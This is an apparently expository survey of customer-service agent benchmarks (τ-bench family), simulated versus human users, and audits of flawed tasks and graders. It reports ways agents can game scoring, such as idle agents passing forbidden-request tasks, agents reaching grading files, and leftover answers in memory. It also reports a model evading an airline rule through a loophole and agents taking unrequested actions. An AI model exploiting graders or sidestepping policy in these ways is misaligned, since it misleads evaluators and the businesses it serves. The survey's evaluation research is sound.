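GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models that Yao and colleagues tested, but it solved only 35% of the airline tasks. Claude 3 Opus solved 44% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 20% and 11%. These models are now obsolete, but their failures show what the tasks require.

Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o retail runs. Four failed because of a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instruction. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. For example, one customer wanted a desk lamp less bright than her medium-bright one. The agent offered her two lamps, and she chose one without checking that it was also medium-bright. In another 25%, the agent made the wrong kind of decision, as with Yusuf Rossi's keyboard. In the remaining 19%, it dealt with only part of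 a request. For example, a customer who had mistyped her address needed it corrected on two orders, but the agent corrected only one.

Yao and colleagues also removed the policy from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4 points, so common sense must have been enough for most of the retail tasks it solved. Its score fell by 22 points on the airline tasks, where the baggage allowance depends on both membership and cabin class. GPT-3.5 Turbo's airline score fell by about one point, which suggests that it had hardly been using the policy.

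### When the customer has to act too

In τ-bench, only the agent can change the database, but in technical support the customer often holds the device that needs fixing. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has a mock phone with 30 tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off.

τ²-bench models customer service as a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Like an ordinary POMDP, this has one state and one reward function, but it has two or more actors, who share the reward. Each actor has its own set of actions, gets its own observations, and chooses what to do based on its own history. In the general model, all the actors can act at each step, but in τ²-bench they take turns.

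| | Agent | User |
|---|---|---|
| Observes | Customer records and the user's messages | The phone and the agent's messages |
| Can change | The account, for example by enabling roaming | The phone, for example by turning off airplane mode |
| Shared reward | Whether the problem is fixed at the end | The same |

Neither the agent nor the user can see or fix everything alone. Suppose the user writes that mobile data isn't working. The agent can look up the account, but can't see that the phone is in airplane mode. It has to ask the user to check the status bar, interpret the answer, and then ask the user to switch airplane mode off. If roaming is also disabled on the account, the agent has to enable it, and the user has to report whether the phone now works.

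We can reduce the decentralised model to an ordinary POMDP by treating the user and the phone as part of the agent's environment. This works because the simulated user follows a fixed prompt, without learning or planning to earn the reward, and Barres and colleagues score only the agent. The decentralised model is still useful to the designers because it requires them to specify what the user can see and do. The phone's software then determines what a status check returns, so the language model playing the user doesn't have to invent it. Barres and colleagues credit this with making the simulated user's error rate lower in telecom than in the older domains.

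### Building 2,285 tasks from parts

Yao and colleagues wrote and checked their tasks by hand. Barres and colleagues instead wrote small building blocks, each consisting of three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create a fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, such as turning airplane mode off.
- Assertion functions test the result, for example whether the phone has service.

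Barres and colleagues sorted the blocks into 15 groups, putting faults that can't occur together into the same group. A program then builds a task by taking at most one block from each group. It runs the initialization and solution functions to check that the assertions all hold at the end, but not before the last repair. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which they chose 114 with two to nine faults each.

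This method guarantees that every task has a solution, and lets the designers control the difficulty. Any route to a working phone counts as a success, so they don't need to anticipate every sensible order of repairs. However, the telecom tasks test only the listed assertions, so an agent could presumably change a setting unnecessarily and still pass. τ-bench is stricter because it compares the whole final database with the correct one, so any unwanted change to the database counts as a failure.

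### What guiding a user costs

A failed support call doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the fault or understood it and guided the user badly. To separate the two, Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three modes. These are the pass^1 scores of two models from 2025:

| Mode | Who operates the phone | What the agent knows at the start | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | The user | The user's complaint | 34% | 42% |
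| No-User | The agent | A summary of the problem and what counts as fixed | About 52% | About 67% |
| Oracle Plan | The user | Every tool call needed, for both sides | Above Default | Above Default, with a larger gain |

GPT-4.1 scored 18 points lower and o4-mini 25 points lower when they had to guide a user than when they controlled everything themselves. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are a critical bottleneck. But GPT-4.1 failed nearly half the tasks even when it had no user to guide, so working out the repair was a bigger problem for that model than explaining it to someone.

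The 18- and 25-point differences also reflect more than coordination. In No-User mode the agent gets a clear ticket with the success criteria, whereas in Default mode it has to learn what is wrong from the user. The simulated user also sometimes makes mistakes, which can't happen when the agent works alone. Adding a mode with both the ticket and a user would show how much the ticket helps. The design is still more informative than a single score, as is VivaBench's, which includes a full-information setting.

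Longer repairs were harder in both modes. With a user, both models scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The gap between the modes shrank from 30–40 points on short tasks to under 20 on long ones. The models failed most long tasks even on their own, so adding a user couldn't lower their scores much further. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that guiding someone gets easier in a long task.

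Agents did better when the simulated user was a patient 41-year-old office administrator than when it was an anxious 64-year-old who finds technical terms confusing. When the user had no described personality, agents did about as badly as with the anxious one, or worse, so leaving the personality out does not give a neutral average of the two.

### A bank with 698 documents

In the older domains, the agent starts with the whole policy and a list of its tools. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added voice tests, corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, and introduced a banking domain where the agent has to find both the policy and the tools. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking domain, which has 97 tasks and 698 documents covering products, procedures and internal rules. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

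The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, where the agent has to find a tool's name and format before using it. Shi and colleagues describe this as an action set that grows as the agent learns. We could also say that all the tools are available from the start but the agent doesn't yet know their names. Either way, the agent is now uncertain about what it can do, as well as about the customer and the account.

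The order of actions can also depend on rules in different documents. One customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects a limit increase while a dispute is pending, and many agents failed because they handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

These are the pass^1 scores from March 2026 with a command line for searching the documents, which was the best method on average, and with only the documents the task required:

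| Model | Searching for documents | Given the right documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

Sierra summarises these results as a rise from about 25% to 40% when the agent has the right documents, but those two figures come from different models. GPT-5.2 improved by only 7 points and Claude 4.5 Opus by 15. Every model in the table failed more than 60% of attempts even when it didn't have to search, so finding the documents was only part of the difficulty.

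Shi and colleagues also put all 698 documents into the prompt of each model that could hold them. The best score was about 12%, less than half of GPT-5.2's score when it searched the documents instead. The full prompt contained every fact the agent needed from the documents, but also hundreds of irrelevant pages. Choosing what to read helped the agents use the information as well as find it.

A language model sorted the failures by cause. The largest of the four groups that Shi and colleagues describe made up about 23% of failures and involved inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, though other accounts had referral bonuses too. In about 4% of failures, the agent believed a customer's claim without checking it. One customer said the bank had approved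 all the disputes and asked for the money, although the system had just shown that one dispute was still under review.

The reward does not depend on how long the agent takes. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly the same with the command line, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long per task. A real customer would notice the delay, and Shi and colleagues argue that testers should measure efficiency as well as success.

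### The same tasks by voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that listen and speak at the same time. A simulated caller may have an accent, a noisy background or a habit of interrupting. The simulation doesn't run in real time, so the language model behind the caller can take as long as it needs to produce a good reply. The agents still have to complete tasks and follow a policy, so their results can be compared directly with results from text conversations.

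In POMDP terms, speech mainly changes the observation function. In a text conversation the agent receives exactly what the customer wrote, while on a call it may mishear the customer. If it hears each character correctly 99% of the time, it gets a six-character booking code right 94% of the time. At 95% per character, that falls to 74%. A misheard name or email address can stop the agent from identifying the caller, and then it can't do anything else. Sierra reports that identifying callers was the main bottleneck for the voice agents it tested, from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

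| Kind of agent, March 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning | About 85% |
| Text, without reasoning | About 54% |
| Voice, clear audio and no interruptions | 31–51% |
| Voice, realistic conditions | 26–38% |

Noise and interruptions explain only part of the gap between voice agents and the best text agents. Text agents that answered without reasoning first scored about 31 points lower than those that reasoned, and a voice agent has little time to reason before the caller wonders whether anyone is still on the line.

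### Scores in late 2026

The older domains are nearly saturated, so they no longer distinguish well between the best models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 also led retail in August with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026). AI Router's *tau2 bench airline* ranks Claude Fable 5 first in the airline domain with 80.2%.

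| Domain | Best score when introduced | Latest best score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | About 50% (2025) | 99% | Yes |
| Retail | 61% (2024) | 92% | Nearly |
| Airline | 35% (2024) | 80% | In practice, yes |
| Banking | 26% (March 2026) | 51% | No |

The early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, because Sierra has corrected tasks and set-ups vary between testers. But the improvement is far too large for these differences to explain.

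The leading models have bunched together at about 80% in the airline domain, although that score appears to leave room for improvement. Ling 3.1 Flash scores 79.3% and costs about 3 cents per task, while Claude Fable 5 costs 92 cents and scores less than a point higher, a gap smaller than the two points that one task is worth. Either the remaining tasks are too hard for all these models, or something is wrong with the tasks.

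One model scores 99.3% on the telecom tasks while guiding a user. An agent working alone can't score more than 100%, so having to guide the user lowers this model's score by at most 0.7 points. The gap between working alone and guiding a user was about 20 points in 2025, and it has now closed for these faults and this simulated user.

Agents still have much room to improve on banking tasks. In Sierra's later update, *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 leads with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. It made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, but its searches were better targeted, and it searched again when the conversation changed direction. Weaker agents tended to search once at the start and rely on those results. Some models took the right actions and then others the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

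By the start of December 2026, the best banking scores had passed 50%. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent test of the same domain, Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5%. The domain has 97 tasks, so the difference between first and third place is less than one task.

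## Simulated users compared with real people

The customer-service scores depend on the language model that played the customer as well as on the agent. In the formal model that Yao and colleagues give for τ-bench, each reply from this user model is the agent's next observation and also becomes part of the state, so the user model determines part of both the transition function and the observation function. If a tester replaces it with another model, the agent faces a different POMDP, possibly with a different best policy, even if the instructions, database and grader stay the same. This also applies to the Gatekeeper in the medical cases.

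A simulator's bias doesn't necessarily cancel out when we compare agents, because it can favour the one that asks less. Yusuf Rossi, for example, wanted to exchange two items in a shop that allows one exchange per order. Suppose a simulated customer names both items at the start 80% of the time, while real customers do so 40% of the time. An agent that exchanges whatever the customer mentions first succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations and 40% of real ones. An agent that first asks whether there is anything else always succeeds with both. The difference between the agents is therefore 20 points in simulation and 60 points with real customers.

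### People on the retail tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The choice of simulated customer therefore changed the same agent's score by about nine points, a difference that would normally look like a real improvement if it separated two agents.

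They then had real people play the customer in 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Difficulty was defined by how many of five simulated runs GPT-4o had passed. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each did four tasks.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50% of the time with simulated users. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had solved them in simulation. With people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulated runs. Across the six groups, the simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 points, a measure that Seshadri and colleagues call the expected calibration error.

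Some of this difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, two sets of five runs will give different numbers of successes about 75% of the time. An agent will also usually do somewhat better on new attempts at tasks chosen because all five runs failed, whether the customer is simulated or real. A second batch of simulated runs with the same prompt would show how much of the 15.1 points comes from chance.

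The results on dialect avoid this problem because they compare people with people on the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White participants who mostly used Standard American English, and 39.4% with Black participants who mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The gap remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was about 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 people of that age were in the AAVE group. Differences between countries were not significant.

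The simulated customer was also a worse stand-in for the second group, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The team recruited by race and dialect together, so the study can't show whether race, dialect or something else caused the gap. But a tester who used only the simulated customer would not have detected it.

Changing the simulated customer's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and city lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points.

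Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. In the simulated failures, the agent alone was at fault in 49% and the user alone in 40%. In the failures with people, the figures were 24% and 62%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore see too few misunderstandings by customers. The 62% may be too high for real customers, though, because the participants were acting out a request from a task sheet, which they could misread, rather than their own.

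### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people from the United States playing the customers and GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three groups of people each covered every task, and 31 language models then played the same customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

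The real gap may be larger. The team used GPT-5 to screen the human conversations and kept only those that GPT-5 classified as good role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. If the screen tended to remove confused or careless customers, the people who remained were easier to serve than average.

The simulated customers also wrote differently from people:

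| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". They later couldn't say which order it was, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent found that a reservation didn't match the trip the customer had described. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway, while the person playing the same customer wrote "Wrong reservation"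 twice.

Simulated customers also tend to disclose more at the start. On 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode".

The index of likeness to people combines six measures and runs from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models with greater general ability were not reliably more lifelike. Calibration error, one of the six measures, gives a more favourable picture. It was about 8 points between groups of people and just under 10 for GPT-4o, so a simulator can write very unlike a person and still lead to similar outcomes. For GPT-5.1, however, it was 17 points.

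Simulators can also rate the agent after a conversation. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, and its ratings were usually more favourable. On a three-option question about whether the agent seemed human, its average was 1.11 steps higher. It rated the agent slightly less favourably than people did on whether the agent had completed the task.

The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's reward too. They judged 71% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. These figures don't show whether the participants or the rewards were wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied even though the agent has sent a refund to the wrong card.

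The team tried to close the gap by telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

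### Keeping to the script

A simulated user can also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tests whether it leaks information before the agent asks, invents facts, drops its goal or stops early. For each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's private instructions into a checklist averaging 5.7 items, then graded the conversations against it. A conversation passes only if the simulated user satisfies every item. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout.

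| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Conversations that kept to the script | Cost of the customer per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 5.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 18.4 cents |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 2.5 cents |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 1.8 cents |
| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 1.5 cents |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 0.6 cents |
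| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 1.4 cents |

The agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points when only the model simulating the user changed. The success rate doesn't measure whether the simulated user followed its script. The agent had nearly the same success rate with Qwen3.6-35B as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Qwen broke the simulated user's instructions much more often. Across all the models, the simulated user broke its script in 24.4% of the conversations that the agent passed.

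The most common breach was disclosing information too early. One simulated customer opened a support call with its name and phone number before the agent had asked for either. The agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average when this happened. Simulated customers dropped their goal much less often, but that lowered the success rate by about 52 points. Early disclosure still changes what the test measures. In successful conversations with customers who disclosed too much, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and asked fewer questions. An agent trained on such conversations gets the full reward for gathering less information.

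The grading has weaknesses. The same model wrote the checklists and applied them, and each simulated customer attempted each task only once. In 54 of 658 telecom conversations, the simulated user failed to perform a required action on the phone, yet 23 of those conversations passed every checklist item.

### Why tools make a simulated user more reliable

Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample from τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 playing both the customer and the agent. They found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of 50 retail conversations, 16% of 50 telecom conversations and 47% of 100 airline conversations. Critical errors, which prevent the agent from completing the task, occurred in 12%, 6% and 13% of conversations respectively. The difference in overall error rates between retail and telecom is probably real, but the difference in critical errors, six conversations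 against three, could easily be chance.

Even a few critical errors by the simulated user limit what an agent can score. At the retail rate of 12%, a perfect agent would pass only 88% of conversations. If the errors occurred at random, its pass^4 would be about 60%, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the agent was inconsistent. The best recent retail score, about 92%, is above the 88% limit, so the true error rate was probably lower than 12% or has fallen since.

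In telecom, the mock phone supplies the facts that the simulated user reports. When the agent asks about the connection, the simulated user calls a tool, gets back "Airplane Mode: ON", and only has to put this into a sentence. The simulated user is also prompted to act only when asked and to do one thing at a time.

Real callers are less orderly and may look at the wrong icon, press the wrong button, or restart the phone without mentioning it. Even when the simulated user has the personality of an anxious 64-year-old, its tools return the correct reading. This removes most of the noise from the agent's observations, as if the agent in the tiger problem could always hear which door the tiger was behind, so the agent has little reason to double-check what the user reports. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model how experts and novices differ in knowledge.

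Tools also don't control what the simulated user says. In all eight telecom errors that the reviewers found, the simulated user ended the conversation before the agent could transfer the call. Jain and Sandhu, using other user models and stricter grading, found that for most models adherence was lowest in telecom of the four domains, at 25% to 78% of conversations. In one telecom conversation, Gemma-26B, playing the user, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool.

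### A faithful user can still be unrealistic

A simulated customer should follow its script and behave like a real person, but these goals can conflict because real people sometimes forget their own conditions. Testers need the customer to follow the script for a controlled experiment, since the agent can fail without making a mistake if the customer drops the goal. They need it to behave like a real person to predict how the agent will perform with the public.

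In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) give an example of the conflict. They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games, and made some simulated users stop too early. The unaltered simulated users wrote more messages than people did, so this change made the group as a whole look more like real users, even though each altered user was abandoning its task.

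The team planted ten kinds of failure, including users who approved broken work. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six. The team's own set detected all ten, though they designed it after finding gaps in the others. When they compared six simulators, none was best at all three tasks: ranking agents, matching the behaviour of real users as a group, and preserving each individual's goals.

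A lower success rate for the agent doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic either. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues found that assistants did substantially worse with user models trained on real conversations, which exposed weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested one such model, UserLM-8B, it scored 62.0 for likeness to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2. They think the agent did worse with models of this type because they followed the role-play instructions poorly.

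The human studies are also limited, because a participant who has been told to return an air purifier won't decide it isn't worth the trouble. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a given point, had it write the customer's next message, and used a second prompt to classify that message and the real one. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making the simulated versions of eventual buyers too reluctant. This may matter little for a shop assistant that handles returns, but a sales agent tested on such customers would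 look more persuasive than it is.

### What simulation can support

The strongest argument for simulated users is that they allow many more trials. Measuring pass^8 on the 115 retail tasks takes 920 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues planned for a little over nine minutes per conversation, and at that pace people would need about 144 hours to test one agent. The simulated customer in τ²-bench cost about 6 cents per task, or $54 for the same number of conversations. Training an agent takes far more conversations than testing one. A person also can't attempt the same task eight times without learning from the earlier attempts.

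Some conclusions also hold when the simulator changes. *HAS-Bench* (2026) compares agents working alone with agents that can get help from a simulated person. On 60 tasks, help improved results with every simulator tested, though by different amounts. This is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on one user model, but it doesn't show that real people would help as much.

Evidence is mixed on whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by simulated users' reactions and again by real users' reactions. The highest rank correlation for any simulator was 0.67. If there were no ties, that simulator ordered 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents as people did. The simulator with the best overall score matched people on about 26 pairs, and guessing would match 18 on average. Such simulators can probably distinguish a strong agent from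 a weak one, but not two agents of similar quality.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that a good score with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator. They are right about what the test measures, but a large improvement that holds across several different simulators is reasonable evidence that people would benefit.

To make a score interpretable, a report should give the exact user model, its prompt and settings, and any tools it had. It should include results with at least two or three user models, so that readers can see whether scores vary more between agents than between user models. It should also give the rate of user errors, with a separate rate for critical ones. Testers need to check both passed and failed conversations for these errors. Some user errors make the task easier, so removing only the failed conversations that contain errors inflates the score.

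The report should then compare simulated users with real people on a sample of the tasks, and say who those people were. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that the sample cover every domain and a range of difficulty, and that the report state whether the agents rank in the same order with real people. The sample can't be very small. With a success rate near 64%, 50 human conversations give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the biggest gap between people and simulators in their study. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 360 conversations, or roughly 56 hours of people's time for each agent.

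## What audits found in the tasks and the scoring

Even a perfectly lifelike simulated customer can't make a score meaningful if the answer key is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of checks for finding such faults in tests of agents. It rests on two conditions:

- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill that the test should measure.
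- Outcome validity: a positive score means that the agent did the task, and a failing score means that it didn't.

Task validity depends mainly on how designers set up the environment, including its starting state, its tools and what the agent can see. It fails when a shortcut lets an unskilled agent succeed or a broken tool stops a skilled one. Outcome validity depends on the reward function, and it fails when the grader accepts wrong work or rejects correct work.

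### An agent that does nothing

Some customers in τ-bench's airline domain ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passes these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline domain (19 of 50). This agent therefore scores higher than the GPT-4o agent, which solved 35% in 2024. In the retail domain, only 6% of tasks are like this.

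The idle agent does the same thing every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every k. GPT-4o's pass^k can only fall as k rises, so testing for consistency makes the idle agent look even better by comparison.

A more careful answer key would not solve this. Suppose one agent looks up the reservation, sees that the fare doesn't allow changes, and explains this to the customer, while another sends nothing. Both runs end with the same database, so any reward based only on the final database gives them the same score.

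The grader should also check the run itself, for example to confirm that the agent read the reservation and told the customer why it couldn't make the change. Refusals have no fixed wording, so a language model has to judge the explanation, unless the policy requires a specific action instead. *Tau3 Bench*, a guide to the files of τ-bench's latest version, lists 32 telecom tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human. When the fault can't be fixed, the grader also checks for the transfer. An agent that transferred every customer immediately would still pass those tasks, so the test should also include faults that the agent can repair. Designers could also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly, so that the idle agent would score zero.

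Zhu and colleagues say the flaw overestimates performance by 38%, but this figure applies to the idle agent. A working agent that refuses the same requests for the right reasons has earned those passes, and the final databases don't show how many of its passes came from such refusals.

The paper calls the flaw a failure of task validity in one place and of outcome validity in another. Both descriptions make sense, depending on how the task is defined. Task validity fails if the task is to leave the database unchanged, because an agent can do that without any skill. If the task is to refuse properly, the grader gives credit to an agent that hasn't done so, which is a failure of outcome validity.

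### Flaws in other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. The size of the errors varied enormously:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Use websites | The grader overlooks irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
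| KernelBench | Write code for graphics processors | The test inputs vary too little | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Do freelance programming jobs | Agents can reach the files that grade them | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Operate a computer | Websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader looked for a command in a log without checking that the command had run. Correcting this and other flaws cut the overestimate by 33 percentage points. On another kind of attack, agents passed in every trial run, so the team grew suspicious and found a shortcut in the network set-up. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

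According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task that a leading model fails in all 100 attempts is usually broken.

Small grading errors can change the order of a leaderboard when the scores are close. Earlier researchers found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, with incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result.

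### What happened when people repaired τ-bench

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and retail task for Amazon. They estimated that errors limited scores to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. They judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account had two cards and the grader accepted only one.

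One airline answer key included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Three other keys contained no actions, although Cuadron and colleagues concluded that the agent should have cancelled, changed or booked a flight. An agent that did so failed those tasks, while one that did nothing passed.

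Correcting the answer keys doesn't remove the advantage of an agent that does nothing. In the corrected certificate task, the database should stay unchanged, so such an agent now passes.

The corrections changed both the scores and the order of the models:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
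| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. The original gap between first and last was only six points, or three tasks, and could easily have been chance. The 20-point gap between GPT-5 and Qwen on the corrected tasks is much harder to explain by chance, so the errors had probably hidden a real difference between the models. Clearer instructions also made some tasks easier, so the higher scores don't come entirely from better grading.

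The errors also distorted the evaluation of SABER itself, a safeguard that asks the user to confirm each change before the agent makes it. SABER's gains were larger on the corrected tasks in four of six comparisons, though Cuadron and colleagues write that they were consistently larger. In the other two, GPT-5's gain on airline tasks fell from 17.3 points to 3.1, and Claude's gain of 5.0 points on retail tasks became a loss of 1.3.

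In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton simply dropped the 24 airline tasks with known errors and kept the other 26. The best accuracy is 58.8% on their leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 83.1% on the one for the remaining 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The 13 agents on each leaderboard average about 44% on the full set and 62% on the smaller one. Dropping tasks avoids arguments about how to correct them, but each remaining task then counts for nearly four percentage points.

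τ²-bench inherited the faulty airline and retail tasks. In March 2026 the maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark included more than 75 task fixes in τ³-bench. Their announcement credits Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified in particular, along with contributions from users and Anthropic.

The best airline scores in late 2026 are about 80%, above the 70% limit that Cuadron and colleagues estimated. The testers may have used corrected tasks, or the estimate may have been too low. An agent can also exceed the limit by making the same mistakes as the answer key. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers say which version of the tasks they used.

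### When a correct solution fails

For one flight booking task, the original τ-bench answer key accepted only a booking with no checked bags, although adding three free bags was equally valid. Cuadron and colleagues changed the task to accept either. This fix works when designers can list every good outcome, but agents sometimes find one that nobody expected.

Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight task but found a loophole that gave the user a better solution. The policy forbade changes to basic economy flights but allowed a change of cabin, so an agent could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. The customer would be pleased, but the airline might object that the agent had evaded its rule. The task doesn't make clear whose view should count, so it fails Anthropic's own standard for a good task, which is that two experts would independently reach the same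 verdict.

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes coding tests that require an exact error message even though the task description doesn't give it. An agent can fix the fault and still fail the test because it worded the message slightly differently.

A reference solution, a worked answer that passes the grader, proves that a task is solvable, but the grader may still reject other correct answers. Designers can reduce this risk by stating every requirement in the instructions and testing for the properties of a good result, as τ²-bench does when it checks whether the phone has service.

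### Resets and frozen environments

Every episode should begin from the intended starting state. In BIRD, a test of database queries, Zhu and colleagues found that agents could change the database and that the software didn't restore it between runs. KernelBench once left correct answers in memory, where the code under test could read them. A proper reset has to clear everything the next agent could use or damage, including files and memory outside the main database.

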